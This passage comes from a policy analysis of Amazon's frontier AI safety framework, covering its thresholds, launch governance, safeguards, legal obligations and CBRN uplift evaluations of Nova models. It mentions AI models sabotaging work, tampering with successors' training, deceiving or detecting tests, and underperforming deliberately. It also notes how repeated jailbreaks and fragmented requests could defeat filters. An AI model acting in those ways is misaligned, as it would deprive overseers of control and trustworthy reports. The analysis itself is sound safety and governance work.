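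A lower threshold gives a company a reason to start preparing while it still has time. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) was still using an earlier policy with a threshold at the full automation of entry-level AI research. It determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross this threshold, but wrote that ruling it out with confidence was becoming "increasingly difficult". It therefore published a report on the risk that the model would sabotage its work. A threshold at the replacement of all human researchers would not have prompted this report. Anthropic has since dropped the entry-level threshold, though it acknowledges in its current policy that adding earlier thresholds may be sensible.

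A single level has the merit of simplicity. Amazon tests models during training and before release, and it applies safety training and content filters even to models below the thresholds. Its staff could notice a worrying trend and act on it, but the Framework does not require them to, because it treats a model just below a threshold the same as a harmless one.

The number of levels can also matter legally. California's law allows several levels but doesn't require them. Companies that sign the European Union's Code of Practice must define measurable levels for each systemic risk, including at least one that the model has not reached. A single level is enough until a model reaches it, and then the company must add another. Amazon may have more trouble showing that its levels are measurable, since it puts no numbers on "material", "reliably" or "high-value". The Future of Life Institute's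 2026 index finds that even the newer frameworks sometimes lack quantitative thresholds.

Amazon has fewer and higher thresholds than Anthropic, but it promises not to release a model above a threshold without protections, whatever its competitors do. Anthropic's 2026 policy presents much of what should happen at its thresholds as recommendations for the whole industry. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, explains that Anthropic commits to some protections regardless of what competitors do, including those for chemical and biological weapons, but not to the full recommendations.

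### Uplift compared with what?

Competitors may still affect whether a model reaches a threshold. The CBRN and cyber thresholds both depend on uplift, which Amazon measures "in excess of other publicly available research or existing tools, such as internet search". On an ordinary reading, a rival's chatbot is a publicly available tool. If it counts toward that baseline, a developer that stays behind the frontier may never cross either threshold.

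In a hypothetical test, novices attempt a laboratory task that stands in for part of making a weapon. Some use only a search engine, some use a rival's model, and some use Nova.

| Invented example | Success with search | Success with rival's model | Success with Nova | Nova's uplift over search | Nova's uplift over rival's model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First test | 2% | 6% | 6.5% | 4.5 points | 0.5 points |
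| Two years later | 2% | 30% | 28% | 26 points | −2 points |

In the first test, novices succeed more than three times as often with Nova as with search, but barely more often than with the rival's model. Two years later, more than a quarter of novices succeed with Nova, which is a large and dangerous uplift over search. But they do slightly worse with Nova than with the rival's model, so by that comparison Amazon could release it without any extra safeguards.

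The same problem can arise without a laggard. If ten developers in turn each release a model with a success rate half a percentage point higher than the last, the rate rises from 2% to 7% without any large single increase. The Frontier Model Forum calls this gradual escalation "risk creep". Amazon's position is more complicated because it also sells rivals' models. If Claude counts as an existing tool, Amazon's sales of Claude help keep Nova below the threshold.

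The wording of Amazon's framework suggests a comparison with the tools people had before chatbots. Internet search is the only existing tool it names when it introduces two of the thresholds, and it gives the same example when it describes uplift studies. A footnote explains that these studies compare people who have the frontier model with people who do not. But the framework introduces internet search with "such as", which marks it as only an example, and the formal definitions of the two thresholds omit it. The Forum groups Amazon with Meta as companies that compare their models with currently available research or tools.

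Several competitors specify the comparison more clearly. OpenAI's High level for biological and chemical threats uses the tools available in 2021 as its baseline. For novel weapons, Anthropic gives the example of a world with access only to the best AI models of 2023. Google DeepMind's CBRN threshold of September 2025 used a baseline without generative AI. Microsoft and Meta, by contrast, explicitly include other companies' current models in the baseline.

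Their choice is defensible because it judges a release by its marginal risk, the danger it adds to what is already available. If anyone can download a better model, withholding Nova protects nobody and deprives its legitimate users. A fixed baseline also becomes less realistic over time, since a criminal in 2026 is not limited to the tools of 2021. Anthropic also argues that if careful developers pause while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace.

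Marginal risk is harder to measure than this suggests. A developer should compare its model with the help people can actually get from a rival's, and a closed model may refuse to give most of the help it could. An open-weight model offers more because users can remove its refusals. A rival could also strengthen its safeguards or withdraw its model, and a developer that had used that model as its baseline would then be adding much more risk than it had calculated.

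A company can use both measures if it keeps them separate. It can use a fixed baseline to determine whether a model has reached a threshold, then consider marginal risk when deciding on safeguards. OpenAI does roughly this. It may relax its safeguards if another company has released a comparably capable system without comparable protections. But it must first confirm that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the competitor's. At Anthropic, if marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to proceed, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must both approve the risk report.

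Amazon defines the threshold by comparison with existing tools. If it counted rivals' models as existing tools, their progress could keep Nova below the threshold without anyone at Amazon having to approve or announce an exception. Amazon could resolve this in one sentence by stating whether other AI models count and, if so, from what date.

### Dangers without a threshold

The most important omission is misalignment. At the extreme, it could lead to loss of control, meaning people could no longer correct the system or shut it down. A misaligned model would reach one of Amazon's thresholds only if it also had one of the three capabilities Amazon lists.

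The Frontier Model Forum describes an emerging consensus on three domains for safety frameworks: CBRN threats, cyber threats, and advanced autonomous behaviour. The third includes the automation of AI research and AI systems that act against human intentions. Amazon's framework covers automated AI research but not systems that act against human intentions. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* connects the two by giving new challenges for human control as a reason to track AI self-improvement.

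Anthropic's misalignment threshold applies when people rely heavily on an AI system and give it extensive access to sensitive assets, and the system is capable enough of independent action and deception that it could plausibly carry out sabotage with catastrophic consequences. Anthropic expects this to matter first inside AI companies, where a model might tamper with the training of its successors or with the evidence about its own safety. Google DeepMind has a tracked level for stealth and situational awareness (a model's grasp of its own circumstances, such as whether it is being tested). OpenAI has no threshold of this kind, but it is developing tests for models that deliberately underperform, copy themselves or undermine safeguards.

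The best reason for leaving out misalignment is that nobody yet knows how to measure it well. The Frontier Model Forum notes that autonomous behaviour has no historical precedents or established methods of assessment, and Anthropic warns that models may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate tests. Amazon could also reasonably prefer no threshold to a poor one, which could give false comfort. In its August 2025 framework, xAI set its limit for loss of control at a dishonesty rate below 50% on the MASK benchmark. The Future of Life Institute found that this number was not connected to any specific threat or safeguard.

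The best reason to cover harm that a model causes without a malicious user is that protections against misuse do little to prevent it. Amazon sells models for agents, so the danger is relevant to its products. A first version would not need advanced tests. Anthropic notes that a developer may initially be able to make a simple safety case based mainly on what its model cannot do. For Nova, Amazon might have needed only a few pages to explain why the model was too weak, or had too little access to important systems, to carry out serious sabotage. That explanation would become harder to write as Amazon's models improved, and the difficulty would be a sign of growing risk.

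Amazon also has no threshold for persuasion. Google DeepMind includes harmful manipulation in its framework, but OpenAI handles persuasion outside its own, for example by restricting the use of its tools for political campaigning and investigating influence operations. Amazon likewise manages many ordinary risks outside the Framework, through its wider responsible AI programme, which could restrict manipulative content without a threshold.

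## From test result to launch decision

A threshold protects the public only if reaching it can stop a launch. Amazon explains in three pages of the Framework how it turns a test result into a decision. The strictest steps apply only to a model that has reached a threshold. Amazon has not publicly reported such a model, so outsiders have not yet seen the company take those steps.

### A model's path to release

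Suppose Amazon is training a model that is unusually good at finding software flaws. Amazon promises to test frontier models during training as well as before deployment, so the first warning could come well before launch. Tests on the unfinished model give staff some idea of what the finished one will be able to do.

The main test before launch is the maximal capability evaluation, which should establish the "outer bounds" of the model's dangerous abilities. Testers need to find out the most that a determined attacker could get the model to do, so they should not assume, for example, that a model that refuses to write an exploit is unable to write one. They could avoid this problem by testing a version that has not yet had safety training, but the Framework does not specify a method.

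The framework commits to several kinds of test, because a single test is usually inconclusive. Automated benchmarks could measure how many hacking exercises the model solves. Red-teamers could use the model to attack a replica of a company's network, and an uplift study could measure how much it helps moderately skilled people hack. These tests produce scores, transcripts and expert opinions.

Staff then compare this evidence with the threshold. Amazon promises tests "as closely correlated" with its thresholds as possible, but it doesn't specify in advance what results would count as reaching one. If the model solved 60% of the exercises and the people in the uplift study improved modestly, two careful reviewers could disagree about whether the model had reached the threshold.

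If they decide that the model has reached a threshold, Amazon must add safety measures, which stop users from drawing out the dangerous capability, and security measures, which stop intruders from stealing the weights or disabling the safety measures. Testers then carry out a safeguards evaluation, trying to get dangerous help from the model with these protections switched on. Amazon commits to both evaluations for every frontier model, even one that falls below the thresholds.

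Amazon gives one example of adequate protection: preventing "reliable elicitation of the capability by malicious actors". Whether a safeguard meets that standard depends heavily on what "reliable" means. If a jailbreak works on 5% of attempts and each attempt is independent, an attacker has a 64% chance of at least one success in 20 tries and is almost certain to succeed in 100. A safeguard with that failure rate could look sound in a small test and still fail against an attacker who automates repeated attempts.

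Senior leaders review the plan for the protections, how the team measured them and the safeguards evaluation report. They then make what Amazon calls a "go/no-go decision". If the protections are inadequate, Amazon will not deploy the model until it finds better ones. Amazon also promises to repeat its evaluations before any major update that could meaningfully increase a released model's capabilities.

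### Safeguards and the security of the weights

Amazon lists its current protections as examples and doesn't specify which ones apply to which threshold. Some change the model itself, while others depend on Amazon running the model on its own servers. Anyone can download Ergo, and the protections that depend on Amazon's servers don't work on copies run elsewhere.

| Purpose | What Amazon does | Effect once others can run the weights |
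|---|---|---|
| Keep dangerous knowledge out of the model | Reviews training data and removes material that could cause unsafe behaviour | Remains, though a user can add data through further training |
| Teach the model to behave safely | Trains it on examples and human feedback, with help from experts | Remains until a user trains it away |
| Resist harmful retraining | Trains the model to withstand malicious fine-tuning (further training by a customer) | Remains, but attackers have unlimited attempts |
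| Stop dangerous requests and answers | Filters what goes into the model and what comes out | Disappears unless the user installs filters |
| Repair failures after launch | Escalates reported incidents and fixes jailbreaks | Helps only people who adopt the repaired version |
| Prevent theft of the weights | Encrypts them, restricts access and monitors for intruders | No longer relevant |

Filters are the quickest protection to change, since Amazon can update them without retraining the model. According to Amazon's G7 disclosure, the service for the text-producing Nova models filters the user's request, then filters the model's answer before returning it. Amazon also claims continuous monitoring after release, yet it says that Bedrock does not "store or review" customers' requests. Both claims can be true if automated filters check each request as it passes through. But such filters would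 have little to detect if someone split a dangerous project into fifty innocent-looking questions.

Amazon's security measures are more detailed than its safety measures, and they draw on its experience as a cloud provider. The first set limits who can access the model weights. Staff must belong to an approved group and log in with a physical security token from a company-managed device. Developers work in isolated networks, and especially sensitive operations require a second person. Amazon vets employees before hiring them and watches for unusual access afterwards. These checks matter because an insider may have permission to open the files.

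Other measures limit what an intruder could do after getting in. Amazon encrypts stored model data, including intermediate versions saved during training. Encryption in storage doesn't protect a model while it is running, so Amazon runs its models on Nitro, its own system of hardware and software, which it designed to keep operators out of the machines customers use. NCC Group, an outside security firm, has reviewed Amazon's claims about Nitro.

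These protections are serious, and a small AI company would struggle to match them, but most are Amazon's ordinary security for valuable data. In an appendix, Amazon calls them a baseline for "more advanced security approaches" that it is still developing for models at the thresholds. It does not describe those approaches or name the attackers they should withstand. That makes Amazon's promise to secure a dangerous model hard to judge, because a defence that stops a criminal gang may not stop a government's intelligence service.

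Amazon deliberately gave up most of this control for Ergo. Its launch text, reprinted in eTeknix's *Amazon Reveal Ergo*, makes customers who run or retrain the model themselves responsible for evaluating and safeguarding their deployments. This division of labour is reasonable when the customer is an honest business, but it does not protect against a malicious user.

Amazon can apply the Framework coherently to an open-weight model only if the maximal capability evaluation puts the model below every threshold. If Ergo had reached one, Amazon would have had to protect the weights from unauthorised access while also offering them to the public. The decision therefore depends entirely on the capability tests, which should include attempts to remove the model's refusals and retrain it for harmful tasks.

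### Who decides

When an evaluation result exceeds a threshold, the testing team must report it to the senior vice president in charge of the team that built the model, the chief security officer, and legal counsel. Amazon then leaves approval to "senior leadership", without stating whether these recipients make the decision or what happens if they disagree.

The senior vice president has the clearest conflict of interest, since a delay would hold up their own product. For Ergo, this was presumably Peter DeSantis. The chief security officer is a useful counterweight, because they gain less from a launch than the senior vice president does and would be hurt more by a disaster. Legal counsel may also favour caution, but their duty is to protect the company, whose interests can differ from the public's.

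Amazon does not require an outside reviewer to approve the launch decision or a board committee to see it. Outside evaluators such as Nemesys Insights and METR have taken part in its tests, but Amazon chooses its evaluators and may reject their advice, so they have less power than a reviewer whose consent it needs. This weakness is common in the industry. The Future of Life Institute found that developers' frameworks sometimes lack genuinely independent audits and clear decision authority, though it credited Anthropic with committing to third-party audits.

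Senior leaders might never hear that a model came close to a threshold. Amazon reviews all evaluation results "during launch processes", so someone would see a worrying result below the threshold, but it would not have to reach the chief security officer. If a model in March could almost give expert-level instruction on weapons, and Amazon planned a much stronger version for June, the Framework would not require anyone to tell senior leadership before June.

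Amazon has also made the Framework part of a company-wide programme for responsible AI. It describes a central governance team that coordinates policy and compliance, and other teams that set requirements for developers and assess progress against them "as implementation continues to advance". That wording suggests that parts of the system were still unfinished in October 2025. A central team could catch a product group that skipped a test, but Amazon has not said whether the team can block a launch.

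The decision depends on whether safeguards are "appropriate", but Amazon gives no numerical threshold for this. It could, for instance, set a maximum success rate for jailbreaks after a given number of hours of expert effort. Such a limit would be imperfect, because new jailbreaks appear and attackers differ in skill, but it would make it harder for leaders under commercial pressure to decide what counts as adequate after seeing the results.

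### Training, internal use and previews

Amazon's firmest commitment is to withhold a model from public release if its safeguards fail their test. But the Framework does not restrict what Amazon does with the model while it is withheld.

Despite the Seoul commitments, Amazon does not promise to stop training a model if a test goes badly. It could finish the model, store it and use the same methods to build a more capable successor. One argument for allowing this is that researchers may need a dangerous model to learn how to control it, and a model kept in a secure laboratory is less dangerous than one on sale. But this argument depends on the laboratory being secure, and Amazon has not described its stronger security measures.

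The Framework's ban on release leaves a larger gap around internal use. Amazon has a large retail business, runs data centres and designs chips, so it could give an unreleased model important work without selling access. It tested Ergo on tasks from its own businesses, including chip design. The ban would not prevent Amazon from letting an unsafe model write software for its cloud, although the company's general security reviews would still apply.

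Amazon is also vague about what "public deployment" means. It sometimes previews a model with selected customers before a general launch, and it does not state whether this counts as public deployment. If a hundred companies can use a model, an attacker needs to break into only one of them to reach it. Amazon does not define "frontier model" in the Framework either, so the company decides which releases must go through the procedure. It could fix both problems by defining deployment as any access by people outside the company and by naming the covered models in advance.

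### What Amazon has published, and when

Amazon promises to publish information about its safety and security evaluations "in connection with the launch" of a frontier model. Outsiders can use this information to check whether the tests took place and whether the results support the decision to launch. The table shows when Amazon published a full evaluation under the Framework.

| Model | Launch | Status at launch | Full evaluation |
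|---|---|---|---|
| Nova Micro, Lite, Pro, Canvas and Reel | December 2024 | General | None (before the Framework) |
| Nova Sonic | April 2025 | General | None known |
| Nova Premier | 30 April 2025 | General | 7 July 2025 |
| Nova 2 Lite | 2 December 2025 | General | 27 January 2026 |
| Nova 2 Sonic | 2 December 2025 | General | None known |
| Nova 2 Pro and Omni | 2 December 2025 | Preview | None known |
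| Ergo | 1 December 2026 | General, with downloadable weights | "Upcoming" at launch |

*Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* appeared 68 days after the model went on sale. Krishna and colleagues published their evaluation of Nova 2 Lite 56 days after it went on sale. Lite was the only one of the three Nova 2 reasoning models on general sale, which may explain why Amazon chose it for a full report. Amazon's omission of the two Sonic models is also easier to defend, since it designed them for spoken conversation and could reasonably not count them as frontier models.

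The delays do not necessarily break Amazon's promise, which covers "information" in model documentation, not a full report. Amazon suggests using service cards, which tell customers about a model's uses, limitations and design. AWS (2024) was publishing them for the first Nova models before the Framework existed. A short account of the Framework tests in a service card would satisfy the promise's wording. The card for Nova 2 Lite carries the model's launch date, but AWS notes that its cards evolve over time, so a later reader can't assume that the current text was there on launch day.

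Even if Amazon kept its promise, customers used each model for about two months before outsiders could examine the full evaluation. Someone who found a serious error in the Premier paper in July could only have asked Amazon to restrict a model already on sale, which Amazon could do because it controlled the weights. Amazon has since stopped developing Premier, so Nova 2 Lite is the only model in the table that has a full published evaluation and that Amazon is still developing.

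The order of events matters more with Ergo because no one can recall the weights once they are released. According to the launch text that eTeknix reprints, Amazon worked with specialised firms to evaluate Ergo under the Framework, testing for cyber and CBRN capabilities, loss of control and harmful manipulation. The announcement refers readers to the service card and a forthcoming Frontier Model Safety Report, but does not give the results. Amazon's decision to release the model implies that it was satisfied, but a critic could still find a flaw in the tests after the release. Amazon could have published the report a few weeks before the weights, though this would have meant a short delay or some loss of surprise.

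### The annual review

Amazon's first annual review of the Framework was due by February 2026, but the company has to change the text only "as necessary". No revised version is publicly known. Amazon still pointed readers to the original text in both the October and November 2025 versions of its G7 disclosure, and Krishna and colleagues cited it again in January 2026.

Amazon may still have carried out the review it promised. Staff could have reread the document and decided that it needed no changes, and Amazon had not promised to announce the result. But outsiders cannot tell whether the review happened. Amazon could settle the question by publishing a dated note that it had reviewed the document and made no changes.

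At least two parts of the document now look out of date. It lists the Amazon AGI SF Lab, which has since closed, among the company's investments in safety research. Its three thresholds also omit loss of control and harmful manipulation, though Amazon says it tested Ergo for both under the Framework. Either Amazon has revised the Framework without publishing the new text, or it tested for more than the public text requires. The second would be to its credit, but without published thresholds for these risks, nobody outside Amazon can know what result would have stopped the launch.

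Stelling and colleagues argue that companies should log changes to their frameworks and the reasons for them, because outsiders otherwise can't easily tell a legitimate adaptation from a weakened commitment. They also found that most companies scored near zero on commitments to identify previously unknown risks. Amazon commits to working with governments and experts on "potentially new" threats, but describes no process for setting a threshold for a newly discovered danger. Ergo's extra tests suggest that Amazon can consider a wider range of risks in practice, but the public document does not reflect this.

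### What the law adds

Amazon wrote the Framework as a voluntary promise. California and the European Union have since required some companies to have such a document, depending largely on how much computing power they use to train their models. METR added references to both sets of rules to its comparison of company policies in December 2025.

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Its fullest duties apply only to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models with a very large amount of computing power, according to the California State Assembly's analysis of the bill. Amazon easily meets the revenue test, but a rough calculation suggests that Ergo falls short of the computing threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

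A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per active parameter for each token of training data. Ergo uses 55 billion parameters for each token, so each token requires about 330 billion operations. Amazon would have needed about 300 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁶ operations, whereas developers of recent large open-weight models have typically used tens of trillions. Amazon also claims that it trained Ergo with much less computation than its rivals used. Reinforcement learning after the main training would add to the total, but probably not enough to reach 10²⁶. Amazon keeps the sizes of its Nova models private, so outsiders cannot make the same estimate for them.

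If Amazon crosses the threshold with one of the larger models it plans, SB 53 would require more than Amazon now promises in several areas. According to the National Law Review, a company's framework must cover how it assesses catastrophic risk, uses independent evaluators, secures unreleased weights and governs internal use of its models. Amazon's current text would be weakest on internal use. The law also requires a company to review its framework at least once a year and publish an updated text within 30 days of any material change, so outsiders would know when Amazon had made one. A developer must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, whereas the Framework promises only to share threat information with other companies and government agencies.

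SB 53 would also affect when Amazon reports its safety findings. Large developers must publish a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risks by the time they launch a new frontier model. Amazon could still publish a full report two months later, but its launch documents would have to include the main findings. Amazon has no publicly known separate SB 53 framework or filing, and it may not need one if none of its models has reached the computing threshold.

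These demands are modest by design. California considered a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. The California State Assembly, in its background to SB 53, quotes a warning that early safety measures might prove unnecessary, but that waiting for stronger evidence could leave society unprepared. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the most demanding American proposals failed, while those that became law largely matched existing industry practice. The main change for Amazon would be that it could be fined for breaking its own promises.

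European law is more likely than California's to apply already. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Ergo would reach that if it were trained on about 30 trillion tokens, which is well within the usual range. The European Commission lists Amazon as a signatory of the Code of Practice, so Amazon must give the EU's AI Office both a framework and a report on any model with systemic risk.

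The Code probably explains the wider scope of Ergo's tests. The four areas that Amazon names match those in METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which METR drew mainly from the Code. Amazon may therefore have given European officials a newer framework than the one it has published. The Code would allow this, because it does not require a company to publish everything it submits.

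Amazon has published a summary of the data it used to train Nova 2 Lite, which the EU's AI Act requires for general-purpose models whether or not they pose systemic risk. AI Accountability Lab's *Nova 2 Lite* (2026) records that Amazon last updated the summary on 27 July 2026 and gives the summary 88 out of 100 for transparency. The summary gives copyright holders and researchers some information about where the training data came from, but it does not cover the model's dangerous capabilities or Amazon's decision to release it.

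## Testing Nova for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons

Amazon has published CBRN test results for two models, Nova Premier in July 2025 and Nova 2 Lite in January 2026, and judged both to be below its threshold. For each, it ran automated benchmarks itself and worked with Nemesys Insights on tests involving people. For Premier, three experts rated the model's answers to 120 prompts. For Nova 2 Lite, nearly 800 people took part in a study of whether the model helped them plan attacks, which found that it did help in the radiological domain.

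### What the benchmarks measure

Amazon's benchmarks test what a model knows and whether it can find mistakes in laboratory procedures. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) is a multiple-choice test of knowledge that could help someone make a weapon. The published version leaves out sensitive material, so it measures dangerous knowledge only indirectly. In ProtocolQA, the model reads a laboratory procedure with one planted error and chooses the correction that would fix it. In BioLP-Bench, the model also looks for mistakes in procedures, but it writes its own answer, which another language model grades. The Virology Capabilities Test consists of hard troubleshooting problems from virology laboratories.

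| Benchmark | Format | Nova Pro (2024) | Nova Premier | Nova 2 Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP, biology | 1,273 multiple-choice questions | 82% | 84% | 82% |
| WMDP, chemistry | 408 multiple-choice questions | 63% | 66% | 71% |
| ProtocolQA | 108 multiple-choice questions | 34% | 48% | 49% |
| BioLP-Bench | 800 written answers on 11 procedures | 11% | 23% | 24% |
| Virology Capabilities Test | Expert-level troubleshooting | 15% | 30% | 29% |

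These scores come from Krishna and colleagues, who report Nova 2 Lite's best result from its three reasoning settings. Premier scored only slightly higher than Nova Pro on knowledge but much higher on finding errors in procedures. Nova 2 Lite roughly matched Premier. Its only notable gain was in chemistry, since its lead on ProtocolQA amounts to about one question. Within a year, Amazon was therefore selling a cheaper model with about the same biological skill as its former flagship.

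Amazon describes both models' WMDP scores as typical of frontier models. That offers little reassurance, because the developers of some frontier models worry about this same risk.

Krishna and colleagues also tested whether Nova could recognise 105 chemicals from images of their structures, answer questions about the safe ones and refuse dangerous requests. Nova 2 Lite's accuracy was between Nova Pro's and Premier's, and it handled dangerous requests more safely than Premier. Amazon ran no benchmark dedicated to radiological or nuclear weapons, so its automated tests had little chance of detecting risk in the one domain where Nemesys later found uplift.

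### Outscoring the virologists

Premier and Nova 2 Lite both scored about 30% on the Virology Capabilities Test, above the 22.1% average of expert virologists, who had internet access. Amazon's July 2025 report on Premier did not include this test, so Premier's score became public only six months later. Krishna and colleagues cite the experts' average as evidence that the test is difficult, but do not discuss the models' higher scores.

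Both models did better than the average specialist on troubleshooting questions, which is a warning sign. A written procedure explains what should happen, but a beginner without a teacher also needs help working out what went wrong, such as why their cells keep dying. The result is evidence that the models can provide the "expert-level" instruction described in Amazon's threshold.

However, the models got about 70% of the questions wrong. A novice could waste a week on a suggestion that a specialist might recognise as bad. The test also involved no novices or laboratory work, so it can't show how much more a person would achieve with Nova than without it.

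### Premier's answers to 120 prompts

Nemesys gave Premier 60 prompts on synthetic biology and 60 on microbiology and delivery systems, excluding any question that appeared word for word in WMDP. According to *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier*, the model refused 17% of the prompts outright and partly deflected another 18%. It answered the other 78 directly, including 44 that experts had marked as prompts a model should definitely not answer.

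Amazon reports a "61% false-negative rate" but does not explain what it is a percentage of. The 44 answers are 56% of the 78 direct answers and 37% of all 120 prompts, so neither of those is the denominator. The figure does fit if experts had marked 72 prompts as ones the model should definitely not answer, since 44 is 61% of 72. The rest of the results then follow by subtraction:

| Inferred from the published figures | Answered directly | Refused or partly deflected | Total |
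|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts the model should definitely not answer | 44 | 28 | 72 |
| All other prompts | 34 | 14 | 48 |
| Total | 78 | 42 | 120 |

On this reconstruction, Premier directly answered 61% of the most dangerous prompts and 71% of the others. With so few prompts, that gap could easily be chance. Premier's refusals therefore seem to have depended little on how dangerous a question was, which is a worse result than the 61% alone suggests. Amazon does not report fixing this problem or repeating the test.

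Three experts scored each response from 0 to 10 without knowing other details of the test that might have biased them. The direct answers averaged 8.7 for accuracy, 6.6 for completeness and 4.2 for risk, where a lower risk score is safer. *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models* (Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) describes similar scales that Nemesys used on another company's model. Its completeness scale rated how much of the information needed for the task an answer contained, and its safety scale rated the hazard to the public if the answer became available. If the Premier scales worked the same way, the model's answers were usually correct but left out steps a user would need. The averages also don't show how dangerous the worst answers were, since a risk score of 4.2 could come from 78 mildly worrying answers or from a mixture of harmless and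 very dangerous ones.

Nemesys concluded that Premier routinely displayed a capability that was "necessary but not sufficient" to cross the threshold for biological threats. A model must be able to give accurate expert answers before it can coach an amateur through making a weapon, and Premier could do so. But the threshold also requires that the help go materially beyond public sources and that a non-expert could use it to produce and deploy a weapon reliably. Nemesys had no non-experts use the model, so it did not test those conditions. The study therefore did not establish whether Premier crossed the threshold.

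Nemesys has noted this limitation in existing benchmarks, which Ackerman and colleagues criticise for checking whether a model gives the right answers instead of whether it outperforms traditional sources. They designed their own questions so that ordinary search tools could not answer them. Nemesys called the Premier prompts "uplift indicators", so it may have chosen them in a similar way. If so, accurate answers would be some evidence of uplift but would not measure it.

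The study also covered only biology, yet Amazon cleared Premier for all four types of weapon. Amazon had benchmark scores for chemistry but published almost nothing on radiological and nuclear weapons. It called the analysis limited and exploratory, and promised more rigorous studies of later models.

### The uplift study of Nova 2 Lite

Amazon kept that promise with a much larger study that covered all four domains. Krishna and colleagues summarise it in a single paragraph. Nemesys found that Nova 2 Lite remained "below the overall CBRN threshold" but gave participants a "meaningful performance uplift" in the scientific and technical parts of planning a radiological attack. Amazon responded by strengthening its filters and increasing its monitoring of related topics.

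That paragraph omits most of what a reader needs to judge the result. It does not give the size of the uplift, and a study with hundreds of participants can detect differences too small to matter. It also does not specify whether there was a comparison group, what that group used, who scored the plans, on what scale, or how large an improvement had to be to count. Krishna and colleagues attribute the results in the other three domains to Amazon's existing safety systems, which suggests that Nemesys tested the model with at least some protections on.

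A later paper probably fills many of these gaps. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Amazon and Nemesys of an unnamed model before its release. This is probably the same study, because the paper shares five authors with the Nova 2 Lite report, covers the same four domains and also found uplift only in the radiological one. However, Gupta and colleagues count 527 participants instead of nearly 800. Dropouts and unusable plans might account for the difference.

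The participants were non-experts, in most domains people who had taken at least one relevant university-level course but had not finished a degree in the subject. Each wrote a plan for a fictional attack, and nobody carried any of it out. Nemesys divided the participants into three groups:

- One group planned for a day with a search engine, then revised their plans on a second day with the model.
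- Another group planned with only a search engine and did not return.
- The last group planned with the model from the start.

Gupta and colleagues compare plans written from scratch with the model's help against plans written using search, and they compare each revised plan against its original. The first comparison is more convincing. People who revised their plans had up to four extra hours as well as the model, and no group revised without it, so some of their improvement may have come from the extra time. Gupta and colleagues call the study a randomised trial but don't explain how they randomised the groups.

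At least two technical experts and two specialists in terrorist or criminal operations scored each plan, without knowing whether its author had used the model. They rated the accuracy and completeness of each stage and estimated the plan's chance of success. The model counted as providing "material uplift" if at least one of these measures improved by 10% of its scale, both for plans written from scratch and for revised plans. Each improvement also had to be statistically significant after a correction for the large number of comparisons.

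| Domain | Plans made with the model | Rated expert-level (threshold: 10%) | Material uplift over search | Reliability threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 90 | 69% | No | Exceeded on one of two measures |
| Biological | 94 | 19% | No | Not exceeded |
| Radiological | 78 | 68% | Yes | Exceeded on both measures |
| Nuclear | 91 | 26% | No | Not exceeded |

The model passed the test for expert-level instruction in all four domains, so Gupta and colleagues treat this as a baseline capability that does not distinguish the domains. Premier had shown a similar ability in biology a year earlier. A study like Premier's, which only rates a model's answers, would therefore not have singled out the radiological problem.

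The strict rule for material uplift reduces false alarms but could miss real dangers. An attacker who starts from nothing gains as much from a model that only helps write new plans as from one that can also revise them. In the chemical domain, the model improved the operational side of revised plans but not their science, which did not count as material uplift. The required improvement of 10% of the scale also works poorly for small probabilities. If experts raised their estimate of a plan's chance of success from 2% to 8%, the model would have quadrupled that chance without meeting the requirement.

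The reliability thresholds have a different problem: they vary greatly between domains, because Gupta and colleagues set most of them according to how often known plots of each kind had led to an attack. Experts gave the chemical plans an average 11% chance of delivering a weapon, far below the chemical threshold of 55%. They gave the radiological plans an average of 23%, well above the radiological threshold of 7%. Either score would have exceeded the radiological threshold and fallen below the chemical one. This test also has no control group, so a high score does not show that the model was responsible.

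### How one domain can exceed a threshold that the model does not

Amazon's threshold refers to "a CBRN weapon", which on an ordinary reading means any one of the four types. On that reading, a model that reliably enabled amateurs to build a radiological weapon would reach the threshold even if it were useless for the other three. The Framework has no overall score that combines the domains.

Amazon could argue that the uplift was real but too limited to meet the definition, since better science in a written plan does not mean that an amateur could reliably produce and deploy a weapon. This would be a good argument if the Nova 2 Lite report were the only evidence. But if Gupta and colleagues describe the same study, the radiological domain passed every test that Amazon and Nemesys had set, including one for reliability. Amazon could still reply that an estimated 23% chance of success is hardly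 "reliable", but that would mean its own test was too easy to pass.

"Below" may instead refer to the model with its new safeguards. Gupta and colleagues report that Amazon retrained the model on examples related to the uplift and updated its content filters, and that the model no longer exceeded the thresholds when retested. They give no scores or participant numbers for the retest. Krishna and colleagues do not mention a retest and present the added safeguards as a response to a study that had already placed the model below the threshold.

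Amazon and Nemesys may have assessed the four domains together, which would best explain both accounts. Gupta and colleagues summarise their result as "below threshold overall" with radiological "slightly above". Combining the domains could let good results in biology offset a bad result elsewhere, even though an attacker needs only one type of weapon.

The label matters because only a model that reaches a threshold triggers the Framework's stricter steps before release. Amazon may have followed those steps for Nova 2 Lite anyway, and its decision to add protections was sensible. But it has never said the radiological result reached the threshold, and Krishna and colleagues conclude that the model does not enable "material uplift for weaponization". Their report would have been clearer if they had stated whether the radiological result alone met the definition and, if so, how well the new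 safeguards worked.

### Comparison with a laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people could carry out laboratory work, rather than plan it. The study recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They worked without instruction on five tasks that together represented producing a virus. Half, chosen at random, could use the internet but not AI tools. The rest could use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off.

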